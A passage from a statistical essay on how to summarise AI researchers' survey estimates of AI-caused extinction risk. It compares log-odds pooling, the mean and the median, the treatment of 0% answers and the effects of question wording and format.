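Dividing −204.8 by 84 gives average log-odds of −2.438. The corresponding odds are e^(−2.438), or 0.0873, and dividing 0.0873 by 1.0873 gives a probability of 8.0%.

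That leaves the 15 people who answered 0% and the one who answered 100%. The pool multiplies everyone's odds together, and an answer of 0% has odds of zero, so a single 0% makes the pool 0%, even if the other 1,320 people all answered 50%.

The odds of a 100% answer are 1/0, which is infinite, so one such answer makes the pool 100% if nobody answered 0%. If the answers include both 0% and 100%, as they do in the reconstruction, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined. Adamczewski lists the same three cases in a footnote.

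A larger sample makes the log-odds pool more likely to fail, because there is a greater chance that at least one person answers 0% or 100%. For most other statistics, a larger sample reduces the effect of one odd answer.

### Substitute values

The simplest remedy that keeps everybody in the sample is to replace each 0% with a small positive number and each 100% with its mirror image. If the substitute is 0.1%, each zero gets log-odds of −6.907 and the single 100% becomes 99.9%, with log-odds of +6.907. The 100% cancels one of the zeros, so the 16 people together add 14 × −6.907, or −96.7, to the total:

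L = (−204.8 − 96.7) / 100 = −3.015

This corresponds to odds of 0.049 and a pool of 4.7%. Other treatments give other results.

| Treatment of 0% and 100% | Log-odds pool | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop all 16 people | 8.0% | 18.0% | 10% |
| Substitute 0.5% and 99.5% | 5.8% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Substitute 0.1% and 99.9% | 4.7% | 16.1% | 5% |
| Substitute 0.01% and 99.99% | 3.4% | 16.1% | 5% |
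| Substitute one in a million, and its mirror | 1.8% | 16.1% | 5% |
| Substitute one in a billion, and its mirror | 0.7% | 16.1% | 5% |

Between the largest and smallest substitutes in the table, the pool shrinks by a factor of about eight. The median doesn't move, and the mean changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. (Dropping people does change the mean and the median, for reasons that come up below.)

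The size of each step down the table follows from the number of zeros. Making the substitute ten times smaller lowers its log-odds by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.303. The 15 zeros each fall by that amount and the 100% rises by it, so the total falls by 14 × 2.303 and the average over 100 people falls by 0.14 × 2.303. For the pooled odds, this means multiplying by

10^(−0.14) ≈ 0.72

Each tenfold cut in the substitute therefore removes about 28% of the pooled odds. Going from 0.1% to one in a billion takes six such cuts, which multiply the pooled odds by 0.72⁶, or about 0.14, and lower them from 0.049 to 0.007. For any other set of answers, the exponent is the share of people who answered 100% minus the share who answered 0%.

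As the value substituted for 0% approaches zero, the mean settles at 16.1%, but the pool keeps falling towards 0%. An analyst who wanted a pool of 0.1% could get one by choosing a small enough substitute, without changing any other answer.

With a substitute of 0.1%, the 15 people who answered 0% supply about a third of all the negative log-odds in the total. With a substitute of one in a billion, they supply 59%. Similarly, about 61% of the mean comes from the 15 people who answered 50% or more. High answers still affect the pool, though. If everyone who answered 50% or more had answered 10% instead, the pool with a substitute of 0.1% would fall from 4.7% to 2.9%.

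Sampling error affects the pool much less than the choice of substitute for 0% does. If 1,321 people had answered in the same proportions as the reconstruction, and the substitute were 0.1%, the range within two standard errors of the pool would run from about 4.1% to 5.4%. Across the substitutes in the table, the pool ranges from 0.7% to 5.8%, and surveying more people would not narrow that range.

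Grace and colleagues had to invent a number for another part of the survey, where some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked how many years it would take for a milestone to reach a given probability. They replaced these answers with 100 million years, and report that their analysis was insensitive to the exact figure. This is because they average probabilities, and a forecast of either 100 million or a billion years adds practically nothing to the probability of a milestone this century.

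### The number of zeros

The table below varies the number of zeros in the reconstruction by moving respondents between 0% and 1% and leaving the other answers unchanged. The row with eight zeros is the variant from earlier. The reconstruction can include at most twenty zeros before the lower quartile drops below 1%, so every row is consistent with the published statistics.

| People who answered 0% | Zeros and 100% dropped | Substitute 0.1% | Substitute one in a million | Substitute one in a billion |
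|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 6.5% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 6.9% | 5.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 15 | 8.0% | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 9.1% | 4.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Not knowing the number of zeros matters fairly little if each zero is replaced with 0.1%, because the log-odds pool stays between 4.2% and 6.5%. If each is replaced with one in a billion, the pool ranges from 0.3% to 7.4%. The mean is between 16.1% and 16.3% in every row as long as no respondents are dropped.

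In the variant, zeros outnumber answers of 100% by seven in a hundred, so each tenfold cut in the substitute multiplies the pooled odds by 10^(−0.07), or 0.85. The odds fall more slowly than with 15 zeros. In the top row, cutting the substitute raises the pooled odds, because the only answer that needs replacing is the single 100%, which moves closer to certainty.

Another problem with the column that drops people who answered 0% is that its pool can rise when people become less worried about extinction. Suppose seven people in the variant changed their answers from 1% to 0%. The variant would then be identical to the reconstruction, and the pool would rise from 6.9% to 8.0%.

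Counting the zeros in the AI Impacts data file would show which row is closest to the truth, but the analyst would still have to choose a column.

### What each treatment assumes about a typed 0

#### Dropping

Leaving a person out of an average has the same effect as recording the average of everyone else's answers as theirs. Dropping the 16 people therefore amounts to recording 8.0% for each of the 15 who wrote 0%. That is higher than the answers of the 40 people in the reconstruction who wrote between 0.1% and 5%.

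This treatment would be reasonable for answers that are mistakes. Grace and colleagues suspected such mistakes in 2023 on a different question, which asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with half as much funding, researcher effort or some other input. They saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and thought some people might have misunderstood the question. The extinction questions are simpler, though, and 0% is an intelligible answer to them, whatever exactly the person meant by it.

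Dropping people also distorts the comparison with the other summaries. Fifteen of the 16 dropped answers come from the bottom of the list, so the median of the remaining 84 is 10%, up from 5%, and the mean rises from 16.1% to 18.0%. A pool of 8.0% calculated this way is comparable with those higher figures, not with the published mean and median, which include the zeros.

#### Half the smallest unit

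Another approach is to assume that respondents rounded their answers, and to replace each 0% with half of the smallest unit they rounded to. If they rounded to whole percentages, each 0% becomes 0.5% and the pool is 5.8%.

Substituting 0.5% for 0% errs on the high side, because 0.5% is the top of the range that rounds to 0%. The middle of that range, 0.25%, gives a pool of 5.3%. If the lower quartile on the hundred-year question really is 0.1%, some respondents didn't round to whole percentages. Taking 0.1% as the unit makes the substitute 0.05% and the pool 4.3%. The analyst therefore has to decide which unit to use when applying the rule.

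Because of rounding, an answer of 0% could mean a probability of 0.3% or one in a million. A single number can replace all of these answers if its log-odds equal the average of the group's log-odds. If half of the people who wrote 0% meant 0.1% and the other half meant one in a billion, the right substitute would be about one in a million, and the pool would be 1.8%. But no positive number would be right for anyone who meant that extinction is impossible.

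In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace suspects that many answers of 1% also stand for tiny fractions of a percent. That would affect the log-odds pool far more than the mean or the median. If all 31 people in the reconstruction who wrote 0% or 1% meant one in a million, the mean would fall from 16.1% to 16.0% and the median would still be 5%, but the log-odds pool would be 0.4%.

The organisers' data cleaning could have the opposite effect if it turned "<1" into 1. If the reconstruction's four answers of 0.1% became 1%, the log-odds pool with 0.1% substituted for answers of 0% would rise from 4.7% to 5.1%. That change is small, but it comes from changing only four answers by less than one percentage point each.

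#### Trimming

Trimming makes it unnecessary to invent a value for the zeros, but only if it removes all of them. A 10% trim of the reconstruction leaves five zeros and no answers of 100%, so the log-odds pool is 0%.

A 15% trim removes everyone who answered 0% and all 15 people who answered 50% or more. The log-odds pool of the remaining 70 people is 4.5%, and the same trim gives 5.1% for the variant, so the result doesn't depend much on how many people wrote 0%.

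The drawback is that trimming discards the answers of people who think an extinction-level outcome is at least as likely as not, just because other people answered 0%. If the real share of zeros were 20%, an analyst would have to remove the top 20% of answers as well. Heavier trimming also brings the result closer to the median. A 25% trim of the reconstruction gives a pool of 4.9%, so it would be simpler to report the median of 5%.

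If most people who answered 0% were rounding, the log-odds pool is probably around 4% to 6%, close to the median and far below the mean. If a good number of them meant that the risk is one in a million or less, the pool is much lower, perhaps 1% or 2%. The pool is below the mean in all of these calculations, but it can be slightly above the median or far below it, depending on how the analyst treats the zeros.

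### The nearest published attempt

Adamczewski had the same problem when he considered a log-odds pool for the survey's timing questions. He had fitted a probability curve to each person's forecasts. For nearly any year, many of the curves had values so close to 0 or 1 that the software treated them as exactly 0 or 1.

Part of this comes from how computers store numbers. Standard software can represent a probability of 10^(−18), but it rounds 1 − 10^(−18) to exactly 1. A nearly certain "yes" therefore becomes 100%, while an equally confident "no" stays slightly above 0%, which gives high probabilities too much influence in the pool. Adamczewski thinks storing the numbers differently could fix some of these problems. It wouldn't help with the many respondents who typed 0% or 100% themselves.

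Adamczewski tried handling the zeros by winsorising, which replaces every answer below a chosen lower limit or above a chosen upper limit with that limit. With limits of 1% and 99%, for example, answers of 0% and 0.1% both become 1%. He calls the choice of limits "highly subjective" and found that it had a massive effect on the results. He didn't consider the method suitable for a headline forecast, so he used it only to explore the data.

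He found that the ordinary mean of the timing forecasts roughly matched a log-odds pool with limits of about 10% and 90%. The same is true of the reconstruction.

| Limits | Answers changed, out of 100 | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 16 | 4.7% |
| 1% and 99% | 20 | 6.9% |
| 5% and 95% | 41 | 12.0% |
| 10% and 90% | 56 | 17.0% |

The bottom row is close to the mean of 16.1%, so taking the mean of these answers has about the same effect as taking a log-odds pool after raising every answer below 10% to 10%. Adamczewski considers limits of 10% and 90% quite extreme. Half of the respondents had to say when a milestone would reach probabilities of 10% and 90%, so it would be odd to treat those probabilities as too extreme to trust. It would be even odder on the general extinction question, because the lower limit would replace the answers of 55 people out of 100, including everyone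 who gave the median answer.

This weakens the case for the mean if respondents considered their low answers carefully, but it matters much less if those who wrote 0%, 1% and 5% all meant roughly that the outcome is unlikely.

### Five outcomes instead of two

The direct questions have only two possible outcomes, since AI either causes an extinction-level outcome or it doesn't. On the five-outcome question, the pooled probability of the worst category also depends on how the analyst treats the other four categories.

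To pool a question with several outcomes, you take the geometric mean of everyone's probabilities for each outcome, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. With two outcomes, this is the ordinary log-odds pool, because the ratio of the two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the odds. With three or more, the result for the worst outcome can differ from the one you get by treating that outcome as a yes/no question.

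Take two people and three outcomes.

| | Worst | Good | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Person B | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Mean | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Geometric mean | 10% | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 15.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

Both people give the worst outcome a probability of 10%. If the analyst treats it as a yes/no question, both have odds of 1 to 9 and the pooled estimate is 10%. If the analyst instead pools all three outcomes and rescales the results to sum to 100%, the pooled estimate for the worst outcome is 15%, although neither person gave it more than 10%.

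The extra five points come from their disagreement about the other two outcomes. A geometric mean is lower than an ordinary mean whenever the numbers differ, so "good" and "other" are 28.3% each instead of 45%. The three geometric means add up to 66.6%, so rescaling them to 100% multiplies each by about 1.5, including the 10% the two people agreed on.

The effect is stranger if the last two columns stand for "extremely good" and "on balance good". Both people then think there is a 90% chance that things will go well, and they differ only over how well. Pooling gives 15% for the worst outcome if the two good categories are kept separate and 10% if they are merged first, so the result depends partly on how many good categories the questionnaire has.

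One could also pool each category separately as a yes/no question. In the example, this gives 10% for the worst outcome and 40% for each of the others. These add up to only 90%, and the medians also fail to add up to 100%. The linear pool avoids both problems. It gives 10%, 45% and 45%, and merging categories before or after averaging makes no difference.

Zeros cause even more trouble with five categories. In 2022, according to AI Impacts, a quarter of respondents put 0% on the worst category, and each of the other four almost certainly got a 0% from at least one of the 559 respondents. All five geometric means would then be zero, leaving nothing to rescale. An analyst would have to replace the zeros in all five categories and reduce each affected person's other answers to keep their total at 100%.

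Treating the worst category as a yes/no question makes more sense for comparison with the direct questions, because it keeps disagreements about good outcomes from affecting the estimate. This method still requires replacing answers of 0% with another value.

### Extremizing

Some analysts extremize the pooled estimate, which means moving it further from 50% by multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1. They do this because forecasters often have different evidence, and each stays closer to 50% than they would if they knew what the others know. If ten people each have a separate reason to think something is unlikely, the ten reasons together may justify a lower probability than any one person gave. In the reconstruction, with a substitute of 0.1%, a factor of 1.5 turns log-odds of −3.015 into −4.523, and the pool falls from 4.7% to 1.1%. A factor of 2 lowers it to 0.2%. Extremizing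 also magnifies the effect of the substitute. Without extremizing, replacing the zeros with 0.5% gives a pool about three times as high as replacing them with one in a million (5.8% against 1.8%). With a factor of 1.5, it is about six times as high (1.5% against 0.25%). The case for extremizing also depends on respondents having separate evidence, and AI researchers who have read the same papers and heard the same arguments may share most of theirs.

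## How the wording of the question changes each summary

Changing the wording of the question changes the results, and sometimes a narrower event gets a higher estimate than a wider event that includes it. A coherent respondent would never answer this way, because the wider event is at least as likely. Different people answered the different versions, but random groups of coherent people should still, on average, give the wider event an estimate at least as high.

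The table below compares the other three questions with the general question in 2023. That year, 47% of the people who got the general question answered 10% or more.

| Compared with the general question | Change in the mean that logic allows | Median | Mean | Change in the mean, in standard errors | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control | None or a fall | +5 points | +3.2 points | 2.7 | +4 points |
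| Hundred-year | None or a fall | No change | −1.8 points | 1.7 | −6 points |
| Five-outcome, worst category | Probably none or a rise | No change | −7.2 points | At least 9 | −9 points |

Two of the three means moved in the wrong direction. The median moved only for the loss-of-control question, where the share answering 10% or more changed least. That share was already close to half on the general question, so a rise of four percentage points doubled the median.

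A log-odds pool for each wording would need the individual answers, especially the number of zeros in each group. The published tables don't contain them.

### Loss of control

The mean answer was 19.4% for the question about human inability to control advanced AI causing an extinction-level outcome, and 16.2% for the general question about future AI advances causing one. The general question should get the higher answers, because it covers loss of control as well as other routes, such as somebody deliberately using an AI system that works as intended.

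To find out whether chance could explain the gap, we need the standard error of the difference. This is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors:

√(0.63² + 1.01²) = 1.19 points

The 2023 gap of 3.2 points is about 2.7 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about seven times in a thousand. The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but the groups were so small that it was only about 1.8 standard errors, which chance would produce about eight times in a hundred. Averaging the two years, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gap of 3.5 points, or 3.2 standard errors.

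Random assignment rules out systematic differences between the groups, such as more safety researchers choosing the loss-of-control question, but one group could still have more worried people by chance. Readers can check for this in the answer file, because nearly everyone had already answered the five-outcome question. If the loss-of-control group was unusually worried to begin with, its answers to the five-outcome question should also be higher.

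Some changes of wording make little difference. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents an extra example of AI safety research, about bias in AI models, before asking how much society should prioritise such research. The answers were practically the same with and without the extra example (p = 0.564).

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" describes the answers to the three extinction questions as "mostly consistent". That is fair with regard to the size of the gap, since 3.2 points is small next to standard deviations of 23 and 26 points, but the direction of the gap is harder to explain.

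#### Why a narrower event might look more likely

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this kind of error in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They called it the conjunction fallacy, which means judging "A and B" more likely than A alone. In one of their experiments, some professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although its event required both the break in relations and an invasion. As in the AI survey, each forecaster saw only one version.

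Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed a more general account, called support theory. According to this theory, people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. A description gains support from the reasons and scenarios it brings to mind, and

judged probability = support for the event / (support for the event + support for the alternative)

Respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to work out how AI could cause extinction, and somebody who can't think of a way in a few seconds may write 1%. The wording "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" suggests a way. Support theory predicts only that the probabilities of the parts, judged separately, will add up to at least as much as the probability of the whole. This allows a single part to seem more likely than the whole, but the theory doesn't predict that it will.

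Answers to the survey's timing questions are inconsistent in a similar way, but by much more. Grace and colleagues give 2047 as the date for a 50% chance of HLMI and 2116 as the date for a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation. Yet machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. The people who got the occupations question began by estimating dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated.

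Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes this gap, but suggest thinking through specific examples may have changed people's expectations. In support theory, hard examples add support to "not yet", just as naming a cause adds support to extinction.

#### Explanations that don't involve a fallacy

Some respondents may have read the loss-of-control question as conditional. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that humans lose control of AI, and a 50% chance of an extinction-level outcome if they do. The right answer is 10%. But a respondent can read "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a given, and will then answer 50%. If 8% of respondents each answered 40 points too high for this reason, they would produce the whole 3.2-point gap.

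The spread of the answers fits this explanation reasonably well. The inferred lower quartile is the same on both questions, but the upper quartile is ten points higher on the loss-of-control question. Four more people in a hundred answered 10% or more on that question, but moving them from 5% to 10% would add only 0.2 points to the mean. Most of the gap must come from some people giving much higher answers than they would have given to the general question. Support theory could also explain this pattern if only some respondents found the named cause persuasive.

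The second half of the outcome phrase, "permanent and severe disempowerment", may also affect the answers. It is close in meaning to losing control of advanced AI, so people answering the loss-of-control question may think more about disempowerment, while those answering the general question may think mainly about extinction. AI Impacts raises the possibility that the two outcomes bring different causes to mind.

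The published figures can't separate these explanations. A future survey could, by asking one random group for the probability that humans lose control and then for the probability of an extinction-level outcome if they do. Multiplying each person's two answers would give an estimate that doesn't depend on how they read a single long sentence.

### The next hundred years

Here the means are in the logical order, with the hundred-year question's mean of 14.4% falling 1.8 points below the general question's. The difference has a standard error of 1.07 points, so chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time.

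Taken at face value, the two means imply that respondents placed 89% (14.4/16.2) of the total risk within the next century. Sampling error makes this share very imprecise, and the range within two standard errors runs from about three quarters to all of the risk.

The share of people answering 10% or more fell by six points, or about two and a half standard errors, which is slightly stronger evidence that the time limit mattered.

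The difference in the means may be so small because respondents expect most of the danger to come within a century. This would fit their HLMI forecasts, which give machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. If the danger is greatest around then, a hundred years covers most of it. The forecasts for full automation of occupations fit less well. About half of the probability in those forecasts falls after 2116, close to the end of the hundred-year period, which leaves plenty of room for later risk.

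The other explanation is that respondents paid little attention to the time limit. Someone who thinks human extinction from AI is unlikely but worth worrying about may answer 5% whether the question covers a century or all of time.

These explanations predict different patterns in the answer file, because respondents also said when they expected HLMI or full automation. If respondents took the time limit into account, it should change the answers of those who expect HLMI by 2040 only slightly and the answers of those who expect it after 2150 a lot. If they ignored it, each group should give about the same answers with or without the limit. A new survey could also try much shorter and longer periods. A mean of 13% for the next ten years would be hard to reconcile with 14.4% for the next hundred, unless respondents expected nearly all the risk to fall in the first ten.

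The time limit may have mattered most to people with very low estimates. The inferred lower quartile is 0.1% on the hundred-year question and 1% on the general question. If a tenth of respondents wrote 0.1% instead of 1% because of the time limit, the mean would fall by only 0.09 points and the median would stay the same, but the odds from a log-odds pool would fall by about a fifth. An analyst who used only means and medians could therefore wrongly conclude that respondents had ignored the time limit.

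### Five boxes instead of one

The largest gap is between the general question and the five-outcome question, whose worst category had a mean of 9% in 2023. Answers to the five-outcome question should be higher because it assumes HLMI and because its worst category isn't limited to extinction.

A respondent who thought weaker AI was the greater threat could still coherently give the general question the higher number, but only by holding an extreme view. Suppose a respondent gives exactly the two average answers and is 90% sure that HLMI will exist at some point. Futures with HLMI contribute 0.9 × 9, or 8.1 points, to their answer of 16.2% on the general question. The other 8.1 points have to come from the 10% of futures without HLMI, so the respondent would have to believe that AI has an 81% chance of causing an extinction-level outcome in those futures.

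Chance isn't a plausible explanation for the 7.2-point gap, which would be about nine standard errors even if answers to the five-outcome question were as widely spread as those to the general question. Luck in who was assigned which question also matters little, because nearly everyone who answered the general question also answered the five-outcome one.

#### The missing high answers

In 2023, 10 in 100 respondents gave the worst category a probability of 25% or more, compared with 21 in 100 in the reconstruction of the general question. The table compares how much answers above and below 25% contribute to each mean.

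| Contribution to the mean | General question (reconstruction) | Five-outcome question, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People below 25% | 4.5 points | 3.8 to 6.5 points |
| People at 25% or more | 11.6 points | 2.5 to 5.2 points |
| Total | 16.1 points | 9 points |

Answers below 25% contribute similar amounts on both questions, so nearly all of the gap comes from the higher answers, which are rarer or less extreme on the five-outcome question.

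Requiring the five answers to total 100% may well lower the estimate for the worst outcome. On the general question, a respondent can write 60% without considering what else might happen. With five boxes, writing 60% in the last one leaves only 40 points for the other four, including the two good outcomes. Support theory predicts a lower answer on the five-box question because it spells out the alternatives to disaster instead of leaving them as "not extinction".

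Partition dependence could have a similar effect. This is the tendency for people's probabilities to depend on how many categories a question lists, because they start from an even split and don't move far enough from it. An even split is 50% each for two outcomes and 20% each for five. If someone believes the probability is 5% but their answer ends up a fifth of the way from there to an even split, they will write 14% on the general question and 8% on the five-outcome question.

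Those two numbers are close to the survey's means, but most respondents can't have behaved this way. A pull that strong would lead even someone whose considered view was 0% to write 10% on the general question, and more than half of respondents answered less than 10%. The effect could still matter for a minority. If the eight people who answered 50% in the reconstruction were splitting their probability evenly between two outcomes, and would have put 20% in each of five boxes, then replacing their answers with 20% would lower the mean by 2.4 points, a third of the gap.

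#### The same boxes in 2022

The 2022 results are evidence against any explanation based only on the five-category format. The five-outcome question used the same categories that year, but the mean for its worst category was 14%, only 1.7 points below the general question's 15.7%. That gap is less than one standard error. If the format always lowered the mean by about seven points, the 2022 gap should have been much larger, although the small sample leaves room for a moderate effect.

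Something else probably lowered the five-outcome answers in 2023, and it may have been the order of the questions. AI Impacts lists changes to question order and flow among the differences from the 2022 survey, and reports that half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw extinction mentioned as an example. Thinking about ordinary harms first may have made extreme ones seem less likely, or made people see "on balance bad" as the natural category for AI's dangers. The mean for "on balance bad" rose by only one point, which only weakly supports the second explanation. Comparing these respondents with the other half would test both explanations.

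The general question's mean rose by half a point between the surveys. If respondents had become less worried about HLMI, which is another possible explanation, that mean should have fallen too.

#### How bad is "extremely bad"?

Grace and colleagues point out that the answers to the direct questions are close to those for the worst category, "extremely bad" outcomes. They suggest that most of the outcomes respondents had in mind for that category may have been extinction or severe disempowerment. The medians fit this reading, but the 2023 means don't, because the mean for extinction or severe disempowerment is almost twice the mean for the "extremely bad" category that should include it.

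The worst category on the five-outcome question may not contain every extinction-level outcome. If AI systems ran everything and people lived comfortably but could never take back control, a respondent could count this as "permanent and severe disempowerment" on the general question but as "on balance bad", or even "on balance good", on the five-outcome question. The two answers would be consistent. AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear what kinds of extremely bad outcome respondents imagined, and reports that some mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments.

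This ambiguity could explain some of the gap in 2023, but the phrases were the same in 2022, so this explanation has the same problem as the one based on the five boxes.

### A single mean for the three direct wordings

The three direct questions received 2,637 answers in 2023. Weighting each mean by its number of answers gives

(1,321 × 16.2 + 661 × 19.4 + 655 × 14.4) / 2,637 = 16.6%

The pooled mean has a standard error of just under half a percentage point, so it is more precise than any of the three means it combines. But it is hard to interpret as the probability of a single event, because it mixes answers to three different questions. Half of its weight comes from estimates of extinction from any AI cause at any time, a quarter from estimates of extinction from loss of control at any time, and a quarter from estimates of extinction from any AI cause within a century.

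The pooled mean weights each question by the number of respondents who got it. Grace and colleagues say they set those numbers by considering factors such as the question's importance and the value of a larger sample. With equal numbers, the pooled mean would be 16.7%. Giving half of the respondents the loss-of-control question and a quarter each of the other two would raise it to 17.4%, while giving half of them the hundred-year question would lower it to 16.1%. The split therefore matters little unless most respondents get the same wording.

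The two narrower questions have a combined mean of 16.9%, and including them raises the pooled mean slightly. If respondents were coherent, including them could only lower it, because both narrower events are part of the general one. The pooled mean would then be a lower limit for the general question.

Pooling also hides a real difference between the three wordings. If wording had no effect on the answers, the means would be this far apart less than once in a thousand surveys. The widest gap, 5.0 points, is between the loss-of-control and hundred-year questions. At almost four standard errors, it is the clearest evidence among the direct questions that wording matters. The gap is not a logical inconsistency, because neither event includes the other.

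The pooled mean is still useful for tracking changes over time if the wordings and the share of respondents who get each one stay the same. For a statement about the risk itself, 16.2% is better because it is the average answer to a single question.

Across all three wordings combined, about 47% of respondents answered 10% or more and over half answered at least 5%, so the pooled median is almost certainly 5%. The median for the loss-of-control question alone was 10%.

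### Can a narrower question set a minimum for the general one?

AI Impacts uses the narrower questions to support a claim about the general risk. If some respondents put the risk within a hundred years at 5% or more, and others put the risk from a more specific version of the problem at 5% or more, then the whole group presumably thinks the total risk is at least 5%.

If respondents were coherent, each person's answer to the general question would be at least as high as their answer to either narrower question. The median for the general question would then be at least as high as the median for either narrower one, because raising some answers and lowering none can't reduce the median. Random assignment means this should also hold when separate groups answer each question, apart from sampling error.

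But the same argument works for any number, not only 5%. The median for the loss-of-control question was 10%, so the median for the general question should be at least 10%, but it was 5%. Similarly, the mean for the general question should be at least 19.4%, but it was 16.2%. The mismatch in the means probably isn't due to chance, though the mismatch in the medians could easily be, because so few respondents separate a median of 5% from one of 10%.

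The share of respondents answering 10% or more was about four percentage points higher on the narrower loss-of-control question than on the wider question. If both groups represent the same population, at least about four people in a hundred would contradict themselves, answering 10% or more if shown only the narrower question but less than 10% if shown only the wider one. This minimum has a standard error of over two points, so the true minimum could be close to zero. The actual number could also be much higher, because people who would answer 10% or more only to the wider question offset some of those who would contradict themselves.

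Naming a cause in a question may have raised the answers, so an answer to a narrower question isn't a safe minimum for the general risk. This is less of a concern for the hundred-year question, which names no cause and had a lower mean than the general question. AI Impacts doesn't need to infer a minimum from narrower questions to support its 5% figure, because the median answer to the general question was 5%.

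## Whether the percentages can be taken at face value

Wording changes the answers in ESPAI by a few percentage points, but in one experiment with similar questions, a change of format made the answers more than half a million times smaller. If AI researchers' answers are that sensitive to format, the choice of averaging method matters little.

### Very small probabilities

The experiment was a side project of the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Ezra Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

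They also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Those numbers look reasonable beside the experts' medians of 6% and 3% and the superforecasters' 1% and 0.38%.

In a follow-up, Karger and colleagues asked people from the same sample the questions in a different format. Respondents first saw ten examples of known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

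| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, one reader proposed testing them separately. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, and another would see everyday odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die, written as 1 in X. Without such a test, it isn't clear whether answering in percentages raises estimates or seeing a list of rare events lowers them. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

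Replications would help, but Grace knew of none as of October 2025. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among experts, most of whom had settled views before the tournament. Another commenter replied that an effect of three or four orders of magnitude, instead of six, would still transform the estimates.

The table applies different versions of the effect to the reconstruction. The log-odds pool again counts answers of 0% as 0.1%, and this 0.1% falls along with the other answers.

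| Change to the answers | Median | Mean | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Everyone's odds 10 times lower | 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's odds 600,000 times lower | 1 in 11 million | 1.0% | 1 in 11 million |
| Answers of 5% or less become 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million | 15.1% | 0.006% |

(The 1.0% in the third row comes entirely from the one person who answered 100%. Dividing infinite odds by 600,000 leaves them infinite.)

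The mean is the most reliable of the three summaries, especially in the last row, where more than half of the respondents meant "practically impossible". The median fails completely there, but only because most of the people who typed 5 meant something lower. If the problem affects only people who typed 0 or 1, it matters only for the log-odds pool.

So for the median, the dispute is about people who typed 5.

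#### Grace's reply

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1. It's hard to see why they would enter 5.

This is a good argument against rounding, but the answers from graduates in Karger's experiment are a problem for it. Their median for extinction from any cause was 5% in the first format, so at least half of them typed 5 or more. In the second format, the median was 1 in 15 million. Rounding can't explain that difference. More likely, many had no definite number in mind and produced one that suited the question. In that case, the tiny answer isn't their real view either, and Grace says it would remain an open question which format gives more reliable answers.

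Her second argument is that if 5% really means less than 1%, the higher answers are hard to explain. Many respondents gave answers such as 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they too meant minuscule chances. It would also be strange if plenty of people truly held estimates above 10% and hardly any held estimates near 5%. This argument is persuasive for the mean, because most of the mean comes from the high answers.

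The third argument is that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% on the direct questions for those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", against 5% for those who had thought "little" or "very little". If examples of rare events brought estimates down for good, the first group should have given lower answers, since people who think about the subject for long enough will meet such examples.

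The difference is probably smaller than it sounds. Hardly anyone answers exactly 9%, so a median of 9% suggests that the group split almost evenly between answers below 10% and answers of 10% or more. In the whole sample, 47% of those asked the general question answered 10% or more.

There is also a selection problem, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Worried people have a reason to keep thinking about AI risk. Someone who considered it briefly and put the risk at one in a million may never have returned to it, and would then tick "a little" when asked how much thought they had given the subject.

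The preprint has another comparison that looks much stronger, but its two figures can't both be right. It reports that, on the five-outcome question, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot gave the worst category more than 10%, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little. Together that is about 1,000 people, but only about 1,020 of all 2,704 respondents gave the worst category at least 10%. Only about 20 of the roughly 970 people who had given the matter a moderate amount of thought could then have done so. The next table in the same appendix also gives a median of 5% both for people who had thought more and for those who had thought less, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The comparison of medians on the direct questions doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence.

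Grace's reply makes it unlikely that the 5% median is an artefact of rounding. It doesn't show that the researchers would have given the same estimates after reading the odds of a lightning strike or of a newborn becoming president. They are more used to probabilities than the average graduate, but nobody has run the experiment on them.

### Fifty-fifty and other round numbers

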